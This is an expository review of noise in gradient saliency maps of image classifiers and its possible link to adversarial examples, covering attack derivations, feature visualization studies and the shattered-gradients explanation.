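# Noise in gradient saliency maps and its relation to adversarial examples

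## Saliency maps, adversarial examples and the gradient they share

A gradient saliency map shows how sensitive an image classifier is to each pixel of a particular image. The brighter the pixel on the map, the more a tiny change in its colour would move the classifier's score for a given class. Researchers use these maps to explain a neural network's decisions, hoping that the bright pixels will trace the object it recognised, but for ordinarily trained networks they do so only loosely. Much of the map is saliency noise, meaning scattered bright pixels, often on the background, that a person cannot match to anything in the image.

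The same networks are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. Attackers usually find the change by computing the gradient that a saliency map displays, or a closely related one. The speckle and the attacks may therefore have a common cause, and researchers have proposed several. They disagree about whether the noise comes from how researchers measure sensitivity, the network's architecture, its training, or the features it has learned to use.

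### From pixels to scores

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers. A convolutional network passes this list through a stack of layers. A convolution layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input and outputs the weighted sum of the values under the filter at each position. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative value with zero. Pooling shrinks the result by replacing each small block of values with its maximum (max-pooling) or mean (average-pooling). A convolution layer can also shrink its output through its stride, the distance the filter moves between sums. With a stride of 2, the filter skips every other position.

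At the end of the stack the network produces one number for each class, the score (or logit), and its answer is the class with the highest score. A function called softmax turns all the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which equals −log p_c for an image of class c.

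### The saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave the saliency map its standard form in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with a linear classifier, S(x) = w·x + b, in which the size of each weight in w measures how much the corresponding pixel affects the score. A deep network's score is highly nonlinear in the pixels, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and that function's weights are the partial derivatives of the score with respect to each input value. Together, these derivatives form the input gradient, ∇S(x). To display it as an image, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest across the three colour channels at each pixel.

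A single backward pass computes the whole gradient by applying the chain rule layer by layer, starting from the score. At a convolution, the gradient passes through a flipped copy of the filter. At a ReLU, it continues only where the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass, and at a max-pooling layer, it goes only to the largest value in each block. ReLU and max-pooling layers therefore act as switches, and two of the explanations of saliency noise start from this behavior.

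The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines a gradient saliency map as showing the effect of an infinitesimal change to each pixel, independently of the rest. This definition doesn't cover larger changes, such as a pixel turning black or the dog's whole head disappearing.

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) shows a typical noisy map, computed on a photograph of a gazelle for that class. The bright pixels are somewhat denser where the animal is, but many lie elsewhere and look randomly chosen. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) reports that the noise often falls on the background rather than the object. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) also starts with a noisy map, this one from an ordinarily trained ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer network.

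Still, these maps carry some information about where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, a contest on labelled photographs. Their network was trained without boxes, and the method got 46.4% of the test images wrong with five guesses per image. The winner, which was trained on boxes, got 29.9% wrong.

The speckle in a published saliency map also depends partly on how people display the gradient. A few pixels have derivatives far above the average, and without a cap on these values, a map can come out almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile.

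### How the gradient becomes an attack

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013. The link to the saliency map follows from the same local approximation that Simonyan and colleagues used. Let δ be a perturbation, a list of small changes with one entry for each input value. Then

S(x + δ) ≈ S(x) + δ·∇S(x),

where the last term multiplies each change by the matching derivative and adds up the products. An attacker wants that sum to be as large as possible (or, to push a score down, as negative as possible) within some perturbation budget ε.

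An ℓ∞ budget limits the change in each input value to at most ε. Each product is then largest when the change has size ε and the same sign as the derivative, so the strongest perturbation is δ = ε·sign(∇S(x)). Every term of the sum becomes ε times the absolute value of a derivative, and the score moves by ε‖∇S(x)‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the Euclidean length of δ to ε. The sum is then largest when δ points in the same direction as the gradient, and the score moves by ε‖∇S(x)‖₂, where ‖·‖₂ is Euclidean length. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove the corresponding rule for the loss and for a family of budgets.

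In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) applied the sign step to the gradient of the loss and called it the "fast gradient sign method". They used it to argue that a model can have adversarial examples without being highly nonlinear. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the sign step changes the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε. On ImageNet, they changed the classification made by GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest change that an 8-bit image file can record. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a simple softmax classifier had an error rate of 99.9% with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

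Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its contributions mostly cancel. If all 150,528 derivatives of the score for a 224×224 colour image had the same magnitude g, a random pattern of +ε and −ε changes would typically move the linearised score by εg√150,528. The sign attack would move it by 150,528εg, about 388 times as far.

A saliency map therefore shows the absolute values of the derivatives that the attacker adds up, keeping only the largest across the colour channels at each pixel. This connection is real but limited, because the attack depends on the sum of the absolute derivatives, while saliency noise depends on how they are arranged across the image. Randomly shuffling the derivatives of a clean, dog-shaped map would turn it into speckle but leave ε‖∇S‖₁ unchanged. Large gradients make a network easy to attack, but nothing in the derivation requires them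 to look noisy, so any claim that the noise and the vulnerability share a cause needs a further argument for why a network whose gradient is large in total should also have a scattered one.

The first-order approximation is exact only for infinitely small steps. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that higher-order terms could in principle dominate for finite steps, but their experiments suggest that the first-order term dominates in practice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues attacked networks with many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each. They found that the resulting perturbations correlated less with the gradient at the original image as the allowed perturbation size grew, and some even pointed partly against it. The gradient at the original image therefore describes the first step of an attack much better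 than the final perturbation of a long one.

### The gradient people display and the gradient people attack

The derivation above attacks a single class score. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss instead, while most saliency maps show the gradient of a score, and the two can differ a good deal. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the relation for cross-entropy. For an image of class c it comes to

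∇L = Σ_{j≠c} p_j (∇S_j − ∇S_c).

The loss gradient is thus a weighted sum of differences between score gradients, with most weight on the rival classes that the network finds most probable. When the network is nearly certain of its answer, the rival classes' probabilities p_j are all tiny and so is the loss gradient, but the sign step depends only on the gradient's direction.

Differences are also what an attacker needs, since the answer changes only when some other class overtakes c. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, put this into a formula for the distance to the nearest change of answer, valid as long as the linear approximation holds: the smallest value, over all rival classes j, of

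(S_c − S_j) / ‖∇S_c − ∇S_j‖₂.

According to Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, the score gradient shown in a saliency map can differ arbitrarily from the loss gradient used in an attack. Adding the same function g of the image to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The loss, its gradient and every adversarial example therefore stay the same too. But each score gradient gains ∇g, which can be any pattern. One could therefore add noise to a network's saliency maps, or hide noise that was there, without making the network any easier or harder to fool.

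This proves only what is possible, and ordinary training does not aim to do anything like it. Srinivas and Fleuret find it puzzling that the score gradients of standard networks have as much structure as they do. Still, an observation about score gradients may not apply to attacks, so it matters which of the two an experiment has measured.

Adversarial training, the standard defence, works with the loss. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, it looks for the weights θ that minimise the average over the training data of

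max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y),

where y is the correct label and δ ranges over all perturbations within the budget. In practice each training step has two parts. The trainer first attacks the current network, usually with several sign steps on the loss gradient, pulling the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Then the trainer updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a cheaper version, with a single sign step and equal weight on clean and perturbed images. Networks trained like this tend to have much cleaner saliency maps, which is a large part of the reason for suspecting a link in the first place.

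### Three meanings of "noise"

Papers on this subject use "noisy" for at least three properties that one can measure separately.

A saliency map has high spatial frequency when its values change sharply from one pixel to the next. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measure this by using a Fourier transform to split maps into waves from coarse to fine, then fitting a line to the average strength at each frequency. The line slopes steeply downward for smooth maps and flattens toward zero slope as pixel-scale detail increases.

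A map can also match the image poorly. Etmann and colleagues measure the match with a quantity they call alignment,

α(x) = |x·∇S(x)| / ‖∇S(x)‖₂,

where S is the score of the class the network picked. When the image has length 1 and both image and gradient average to zero, alignment is the absolute correlation between them. It is a rough stand-in for what a person sees, as Etmann and colleagues acknowledge: it changes with the way one encodes colours and normalises pixel values.

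A saliency map can also be unstable. Muzellec and colleagues measure this with a sensitivity score, the distance between an image's map and the map of the same image with a little random noise added. To test for another kind of instability, one can train the same architecture twice from different random starts and compare the two networks' maps.

These properties often occur together, but they can also occur separately. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, so its map is perfectly stable across inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified only 1.6% of clean digits, but the sign pattern of its weights, which is also the strongest attack on it, had no recognisable relation to either digit. Conversely, a faithful map of a gravel path would have plenty of high-frequency detail, because gravel does. A method that reduces one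 kind of noise may leave the others unchanged, and an explanation of one kind may not explain the others.

### The question and four answers

Is saliency noise a fault of the measurement, a trace of the architecture, a leftover of training, or a true picture of what the network responds to? Smilkov and colleagues wrote in 2017 that one could not tell in advance, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether such noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method. Four explanations have attracted most of the work:

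- The gradient changes so fast from one image to an almost identical one that its value at any single point is a poor measure of what matters to the network.
- Max-pooling and striding stamp a fine pattern on the gradient during the backward pass, whatever the network has learned.
- Training settles how the network responds to the ways in which natural images actually vary, and leaves its response in all other directions more or less arbitrary.
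- The noise is accurate, because the network really does rely on faint, scattered patterns that people cannot see.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same map. For instance, pooling could explain the fine grain, while real features that people can't see could explain the poor match with the object.

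## What visualization studies saw, and where they mentioned adversarial examples

A saliency map describes how a network responds to small changes in one photograph. To find out what a network responds to in general, researchers use feature visualization. They start from random noise and adjust it with repeated gradient steps until a chosen class score, or the output of a chosen unit inside the network, becomes very large. The resulting images often contain a dense, unnatural texture, which several of the researchers who made them compared to adversarial examples. These comparisons are among the earliest reasons to suspect a link between noisy gradients and adversarial attacks.

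### From units to fooling images

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) covered both visualization and adversarial examples. It began by examining the meaning of single units. Earlier researchers had interpreted a unit by collecting the images that excite it most and looking for what those images had in common. Szegedy and colleagues found the images just as coherent when they did the same for random combinations of units in a high layer, so they saw no reason to treat single units as special.

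The same paper then introduced adversarial examples. For an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues searched for a small perturbation r that made the network classify x + r as l. They used a standard gradient-based optimiser to minimise c‖r‖ + L(x + r, l), where the constant c controls how strongly larger perturbations are penalised. Many of the perturbations also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data, so they did not depend only on one network's weights. The paper did not use saliency maps.

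The first explicit comment on the texture of attacks came from work on inversion, which means reconstructing an image from a network's internal response to it. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, recorded the response Φ₀ of one layer to a photograph, then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the layer's response Φ(x) came close to Φ₀. Their network was a near copy of AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet. Matching the response was not enough to get a natural-looking picture, so they added a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, a form of total variation:

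R(x) = Σ [(x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²]^{β/2}.

With β = 1, the usual choice, isolated spikes appeared in the reconstructions. Mahendran and Vedaldi traced them to the penalty's interaction with subsampling, including that in max-pooling. The penalty for a sharp jump is then no larger than for a gradual slope of the same total height, so the solution with the lowest penalty packs all the change tightly around the sampled points. Setting β = 2 penalizes sharp jumps more heavily, which removed the spikes but also washed out real edges.

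The smoothness penalty did not help the images match the network's response. At the last layer, the average error over 100 photographs was 5.3% with a weak penalty and 8.5% with one a hundred times stronger, but Mahendran and Vedaldi preferred the stronger penalty there because its images were easier to interpret. When they lowered the penalty considerably, the match remained very accurate, but the image had "barely any resemblance to a natural image". The network can therefore respond in almost the same way to a photograph and to a meaningless texture.

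Mahendran and Vedaldi mentioned adversarial examples when discussing an apparent contradiction in earlier work. Researchers who had inverted SIFT and HOG, two hand-designed ways of describing an image by its local edges, had concluded that these descriptions preserve a lot of information about the image. But others had shown that adversarial noise can give any two images nearly identical SIFT descriptions, and Szegedy and colleagues had found a corresponding weakness in neural networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi argued that the findings are compatible because the attacks require structured high-frequency noise that hardly ever occurs in natural images. They made this point in passing and did not measure the frequencies of any attack. A follow-up, *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), also applied the same kind of penalised optimisation to feature visualization.

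In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that people could not recognise but that networks trained on ImageNet or MNIST classified with 99.99% confidence, including one that looked like static and was labelled a lion. These "fooling images" are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they don't have to start from a photograph or stay close to one.

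Some of the fooling images came from gradient ascent, and others came from an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutates images and keeps those the network scores highly. The evolutionary algorithm never computes a gradient, so a quirk of the backward pass can't be the only reason networks respond strongly to unnatural images. Such a quirk could still affect which of these images a gradient method finds.

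### Yosinski and colleagues on high frequencies

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* that gradient ascent tends to produce "hacks": extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns, and copies of common motifs with no overall arrangement. They cited work on adversarial examples and fooling images as evidence that such hacks can control a network's output.

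Yosinski and colleagues used a network nearly identical to AlexNet. After each gradient step they corrected the image, for which they tried four options: shrinking all pixel values, blurring the image, setting pixels with small values to zero, and setting pixels that contributed little to the unit's response to zero. The last two options dealt with a problem that also affects saliency maps. Even when a few pixels already show the object, the derivatives at all the other pixels are generally not zero, so gradient ascent also adds patterns there that raise the response a little. After trying 300 random combinations of settings, they kept four that produced recognisable objects.

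They also proposed a reason for the high frequencies. Natural images contain more energy in coarse patterns than in fine ones, so first-layer filters tuned to coarse patterns respond much more strongly. On ImageNet photographs, the five edge filters tuned to the coarsest patterns had an average output of 90, about 17 times the 5.4 average for the five tuned to the finest. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds of filter may need much larger weights on the fine ones to compensate. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by those same weights, which would make fine patterns dominate the result.

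On this account the gradient is correct. A change of fixed size in the fine detail does affect the score more, because it is very large compared with the fine detail in ordinary photographs. Yosinski and colleagues called the hypothesis tentative. They had measured the filters' outputs but only conjectured that the weights were larger.

### Masks that fool the network

Explanation methods that do not display a gradient can have the same problem. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, explained a classification by learning a mask that marks which parts of the image to delete. They optimised for a small mask that lowers the class score as much as possible, and ideally this mask covers the object. In one example, though, the mask left a pole in place and lowered the score by drawing sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky that fooled the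 network.

To avoid these artefacts, Fong and Vedaldi looked for masks that would generalise and that resembled natural changes to an image. They shifted the mask slightly at random during the optimisation, learned it at low resolution and penalised its total variation. They considered the artefacts interesting in themselves but wanted to describe the network under normal operating conditions. That is a sensible aim for an explanation method, but a method designed to exclude the artefacts cannot show whether a network also uses such patterns on ordinary photographs.

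### The Distill article

The best-known statement of the link is in Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), *Feature Visualization*, published in the online journal *Distill*. Using GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, they found that optimising an image without any constraint produced "a kind of neural network optical illusion", full of noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns to which the network responded strongly. Tuning the step size didn't remove the noise. Long optimisation usually also revealed some of what the unit actually detects, but the high-frequency patterns still dominated.

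Olah and colleagues wrote that these patterns "seem to be closely related" to adversarial examples, and later that optimisation without constraints ends in adversarial examples. The second statement uses the term loosely, because an image grown from random noise has no original that it must stay close to. They said they did not fully understand why the patterns form, but thought an important part of the cause was that strided convolutions and pooling create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They illustrated these checkerboards but did not measure how much of the noise the checkerboards explain, or test whether removing them would make a network harder to attack.

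Most of their discussion of noise is about how to suppress it. They arrange the methods on a spectrum, from no constraint at all to giving up on synthesis and searching a dataset for real images that excite the unit. Between these ends they describe three families:

| Family | Procedure | What it suppresses | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency penalty | Penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step | Fine detail of every kind | Weakens real edges too, though an edge-preserving blur helps slightly |
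| Transformation robustness | Randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step | Patterns that work only at one exact position, angle or size | Works best together with a frequency penalty |
| Learned prior | Use a model of real images to keep the result realistic | Anything unlike the images that the model learned from | Hard to tell what came from the network and what came from the model |

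The second family works well against checkerboards because moving a checkerboard sideways by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares. If the network's preference for the pattern depends on where it falls on the pixel grid, as it would if pooling caused it, the steps computed at different shifts push in opposite directions and largely cancel. A dog's ear thirty pixels wide barely changes when it moves by one pixel, so the steps that produce it don't cancel in this way.

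Olah and colleagues discuss one more method separately because it changes the gradient instead of the image. Instead of changing pixel values directly, the optimiser changes the strengths of the coarse and fine waves that make up the image, after rescaling them so that all frequencies have equal energy. Colours can be treated similarly. If x = Az, where z holds the rescaled quantities, a plain gradient step in z moves the image in the direction AAᵀ∇S instead of ∇S. To first order, this direction can't lower the score, since ∇S·AAᵀ∇S = ‖Aᵀ∇S‖₂² ≥ 0, but it is much smoother than ∇S. If fine waves are ten times weaker than coarse ones in natural images, the step shrinks the fine part of the gradient a hundredfold relative to the coarse part.

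The article compares the directions of steepest change for the same network and image under three measures of distance. The ordinary gradient uses Euclidean distance in pixel space. The rescaled version has less high-frequency content than the ordinary gradient, and the ℓ∞ version has more. The ℓ∞ direction is the sign pattern of the fast gradient sign method, which changes pixels with tiny and huge derivatives by the same amount.

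So the apparent noise depends partly on how the size of a change is measured. This fits the hypothesis of Yosinski and colleagues, because the rescaling measures each pattern relative to its natural strength. But it does not make the noise harmless, because an attacker with a per-pixel limit uses the measure of distance under which the high frequencies are strongest.

Olah and colleagues could not tell whether rescaling only speeds up the search or also changes which images it finds. Ordinary gradient steps kept improving the image as the number of steps grew exponentially, so they might eventually have produced the same images. Still, rescaling reduced the high-frequency patterns even without any other constraints.

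### One gradient and many steps

A saliency map shows one gradient, ∇S(x), at one image. Feature visualization adds up many. With a fixed step size η and no constraints, the image after T steps is

x_T = x₀ + η Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} ∇a(x_t),

where a is the response of the chosen unit. An iterative attack has the same form, except that it starts from a photograph, usually follows the loss and has to stay within its perturbation budget.

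Artefacts that are faint in each gradient can grow in this sum. Suppose that every step adds 0.001 to a pattern. After 2,560 steps, which Olah and colleagues used for most of their images, its strength is 2.56. If the contributions had the same size but random signs, they would typically add up to only about 0.05. Repetition therefore strengthens any pattern that appears consistently in the gradients, whether it is a real feature or a by-product of the architecture.

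Each step also depends on the earlier ones, because its gradient is computed on the image they produced. Once a faint pattern has activated some of the network's ReLUs, the gradient can flow back through them and may strengthen that pattern. The image moves away from the training data, and nothing brings it back unless the optimization is constrained. The same can happen in an adversarial attack, but the perturbation budget stops the pattern's growth early.

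Unconstrained visualizations have some bearing on the view that saliency noise is just rapid fluctuation of the gradient from one image to the next. Such fluctuations should mostly cancel over thousands of steps, yet artefacts dominate these visualizations, so at least some of the pattern must be consistent or must reinforce itself once it has begun. This inference doesn't carry over directly to saliency maps. A single gradient may include fluctuations that a long sum would remove, and it may show the artefacts that build up in that sum too faintly to see.

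### How the display changes the noise

Smilkov and colleagues discuss three processing choices that can each change how noisy the same gradient looks in a saliency map.

The first choice is whether to show each derivative's sign or only its absolute value. On MNIST, where digits are always white, a positive derivative clearly means that brightening the pixel supports the class. On ImageNet, Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values. They suggest that the sign depends on context there, since a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one can produce opposite signs for the same class. But absolute values can also hide structure. If the derivatives in a region alternate between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel, the absolute map shows a uniform patch instead of a checkerboard.

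Another choice is the cap on the brightest values, which Smilkov and colleagues set at the 99th percentile. If the largest derivative is fifty times the 99th-percentile value, 99% of the pixels in an uncapped map appear at 2% of full brightness or less. The cap makes the object visible, but it brightens the background speckle by the same factor.

Smilkov and colleagues mention adversarial examples when they discuss the few pixels with very large derivatives. They write that these pixels are not a new discovery, and that Szegedy and colleagues used this property to generate their attacks. How much these pixels contribute to an attack depends on which norm limits the perturbation. If 1% of the input values have derivatives ten times as large as the rest, they supply about 9% of the first-order change in the score in an ℓ∞ attack and about half in an ℓ2 attack. Szegedy and colleagues penalised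 Euclidean (ℓ2) length, so the connection is plausible for their attacks, but Smilkov and colleagues did not test it. The connection also concerns these outliers, not the scattered speckle that remains after capping.

Finally, some methods multiply each derivative by the value of its pixel. There is a good argument for this, because for a linear score the product of weight and pixel value is exactly what that pixel contributes. The resulting maps are simpler and sharper, but the sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge between black and white will appear in the product even if the gradient has no edge there. And if black has the value zero, a black ball on a white background is always zero in the map, however much the classifier depends on it. A clean map of this kind is therefore weak evidence that the gradient is clean.

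### Newer networks and newer doubts

The methods Olah and colleagues developed for GoogLeNet worked less well on later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues applied these methods to a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches and processes them together instead of sliding filters over the image. They made ten visualizations for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and compared their average frequency spectrum with that of real ImageNet photographs. The visualizations had far more energy at high frequencies. They report that they did not see this in older networks such as LeNet and VGG.

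This is some evidence against pooling as the main cause of the noise, because VGG contains several max-pooling layers and a standard ViT has none, although the step that divides the image into patches amounts to a convolution with a large stride. The comparison is imperfect because the optimisation method was developed for the older networks and may suit them better.

Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, replaced the penalties with a hard constraint. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural images and optimises only the phases, so excess high-frequency energy cannot build up.

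An ablation by Fel and colleagues, which removed parts of their method one after another, suggests that noisier images can score higher. On FlexiViT, a variant of the vision transformer, the class score was 5.12 with the full method. It rose to 11.7 after they removed a transparency mask, the random cropping and the added noise, while the images became less similar to real photographs of the class. Because the less natural images produced higher scores, they can't be dismissed as failures of the optimiser. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualization may have to depart from the frequency spectrum of natural images to show some of what a network has learned. They, too, associate high-frequency patterns with sensitivity to adversarial examples, but they base this on earlier work and did not attack the networks themselves.

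In an experiment with 174 participants, each person saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and guessed which copy would excite a given unit more. People who had seen the cleaner MACO images did better than people who had seen images made with the earlier method of Olah and colleagues. People who had seen the earlier method's images did not do significantly better than people who had seen no visualization.

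Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, questioned whether even clean visualizations show how a network handles natural images. They first built networks designed to produce misleading visualizations. One had an added classifier that distinguished natural images from visualizations with 99.49% accuracy and switched the unit to a different behaviour for visualizations. The units' visualizations could then show almost anything, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

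They then examined an unmodified Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). For each layer, they measured how similar the activations for a visualization of a class were to those for photographs of that class. A score of 1 means the similarity typical of two photographs from the same class, and 0 means the similarity typical of photographs from different classes. The visualizations scored near 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

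These visualizations came from the regularised method of Olah and colleagues, which removed the visible noise, but the network still did not process them like photographs. This criticism does not apply directly to saliency maps, because they take the gradient at a real photograph. Geirhos and colleagues did not run adversarial examples through the same comparison, which might have shown whether the network processes attacked photographs in a similarly unusual way.

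In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) used gradient ascent on a class score to produce both feature visualizations and adversarial examples. To make a visualization, they started from random noise and took 1,000 steps on the image's Fourier components. To make an adversarial example that the network would assign to a class they chose, they started from a photograph and took 30 steps on its pixels, limiting the change to each one. They demonstrated the attack on photographs of a ladybird, a monarch butterfly and a pineapple.

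The attack also included a total variation penalty, which favours smooth perturbations. If it worked as intended, a perturbation can fool a network without being as jagged as the raw gradient. But the penalty's weight was only 0.0001, and Zhu and Cangelosi do not report how much it smoothed the perturbations.

The perturbations formed a visible grid on a vision transformer, but the grid was weaker or absent on ResNet50V2, a convolutional network. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that the transformer's division of the image into patches might cause the grid. However, they allowed a pixel change of 0.05 for the transformer and only 0.01 for the ResNet, so the perturbations also differed in strength. They attribute the noise in ordinary pixel-space visualizations to the same high-frequency sensitivity that attacks exploit, again citing earlier work instead of testing the claim.

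### A resemblance without a test

These studies show that the artefacts and the attacks can look alike and that the same procedure can produce both, but this isn't enough to identify a cause. Feature visualizations and attacks follow the same kind of derivative, so any consistent pattern in it will tend to appear in both, whether the pattern is a checkerboard left by pooling, an arbitrary response that training never corrected or a real feature that people cannot see. To tell these causes apart, a study has to change a suspected cause, such as the pooling layers or the training, and then measure both the noise and how easily the network is fooled, which none of the visualization studies did.

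## The view that the gradient changes too fast to be a good measure

One explanation is that saliency maps are noisy because they use the derivative at a single point. If the score rises and falls rapidly as the image changes by amounts too small to see, its slope at any one point is a poor guide to how much a pixel matters, even if the gradient is computed correctly.

Smilkov and colleagues proposed this explanation and supported it with a plot. They added one random noise pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to a photograph and moved in a straight line from the clean image to the noisy one. The two images look the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the path correctly. They tracked the derivatives of the score with respect to the red, green and blue values of a single pixel, each as a fraction of the largest derivative in the gradient. All three changed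 substantially. The same pixel could therefore look bright in one saliency map and dark in the map of an indistinguishable image.

They saw no reason to expect anything smoother, since ordinary training doesn't aim for gradients that vary gently. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, so its gradient stays constant as long as the same ReLUs are on and jumps when one of them switches. Many newer networks avoid these jumps by using smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU instead of ReLU, as *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. But the gradient of a smooth function can still change very quickly, so the explanation could hold for these networks too.

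### A ripple in one dimension

A function of one variable shows how this could work:

f(t) = t + 0.01 sin(1000t).

The function f(t) = t + 0.01 sin(1000t) never differs from t by more than 0.01, so its graph looks like a straight line. But its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000t), which swings between −9 and 11. Differentiation multiplies the height of the ripple by its frequency, so a ripple too small to see in f dominates the derivative. If every pixel had a ripple like this and the ripples were out of phase, neighbouring pixels would have unrelated slopes and the saliency map would be speckled, even though every pixel mattered equally.

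Adding Gaussian noise to t and averaging the slope removes the ripple. If the noise has standard deviation σ, averaging multiplies a wave of frequency ω by exp(−σ²ω²/2). With σ = 0.01 and ω = 1000, that factor is e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². The averaged slope is 1, which is correct for any change large enough to notice.

The ripple makes the gradient noisy, but it does not create an adversarial example. At t = 0 the slope is 11, so the linear approximation predicts that a step of 0.1 will raise f by 1.1. The actual rise is only about 0.095, because the ripple goes up and down about 16 times during the step and its effect doesn't accumulate. This holds only for steps much longer than the ripple's period. Over a step of 0.001, the ripple can contribute nearly 0.01, about ten times as much as the underlying trend, and such contributions could add up across many pixels.

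A network could have both ripples and adversarial examples. Suppose the score is the sum of f over all 150,528 inputs of a colour image, with the ripples out of phase with one another. The slope then has the right sign at only about 53% of the inputs. A sign attack with steps much longer than the ripple would still move the score about 25 times as far as random noise of the same size, because the small majority of correct signs adds up over so many inputs. Without the ripples, the factor would be about 388, as in the earlier calculation. So a successful one-step attack does not prove that the gradient is free of ripples. In this model, though, the vulnerability comes entirely from the trend, and the ripples only weaken the attack.

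### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, give a reason to expect the gradient to fluctuate rapidly in deep networks. They were studying why very deep networks are hard to train, not saliency maps. They first took networks with a single number as input and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

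A ReLU network's gradient is a sum over all paths from the input to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is active. In a network with random weights, the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through the paths that are active for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that half of the ReLUs in each layer are active for any given input and a quarter are active for both. Each layer then halves the share of one input's active paths that are also active for the other. The correlation after L layers is therefore 1/2^L, which is about 0.001 for 10 layers and 0.00000006 for 24.

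Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decay to (3/4)^L. If the network also uses batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of images, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. Scaling down each layer's contribution slows the decay further. With a factor of 0.1, the predicted correlation in a 100-layer network is still 0.7. Balduzzi and colleagues tested the general pattern on convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The gradients lost their structure much faster with depth in networks without skip connections.

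The theory of shattered gradients may not explain speckled maps, because it covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease as training proceeds. Their assumption about shared ReLUs also suits two unrelated inputs better than two nearly identical photographs, which should leave most ReLUs in the same state. Finally, the theory describes correlations between gradients at different inputs, not between neighbouring pixels of one map.

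The theory also predicts that networks with skip connections should have much less noisy saliency maps, which doesn't fit the evidence very well. The noisy map that Lunk and colleagues start from comes from a ResNet-50, which has skip connections. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* reports that ResNet-50 gave slightly less noisy maps than the shallower ResNet-18. This is weak evidence, because the observation was informal and the maps already included smoothing, but if depth were the main problem, one would expect the deeper network's maps to be noisier.

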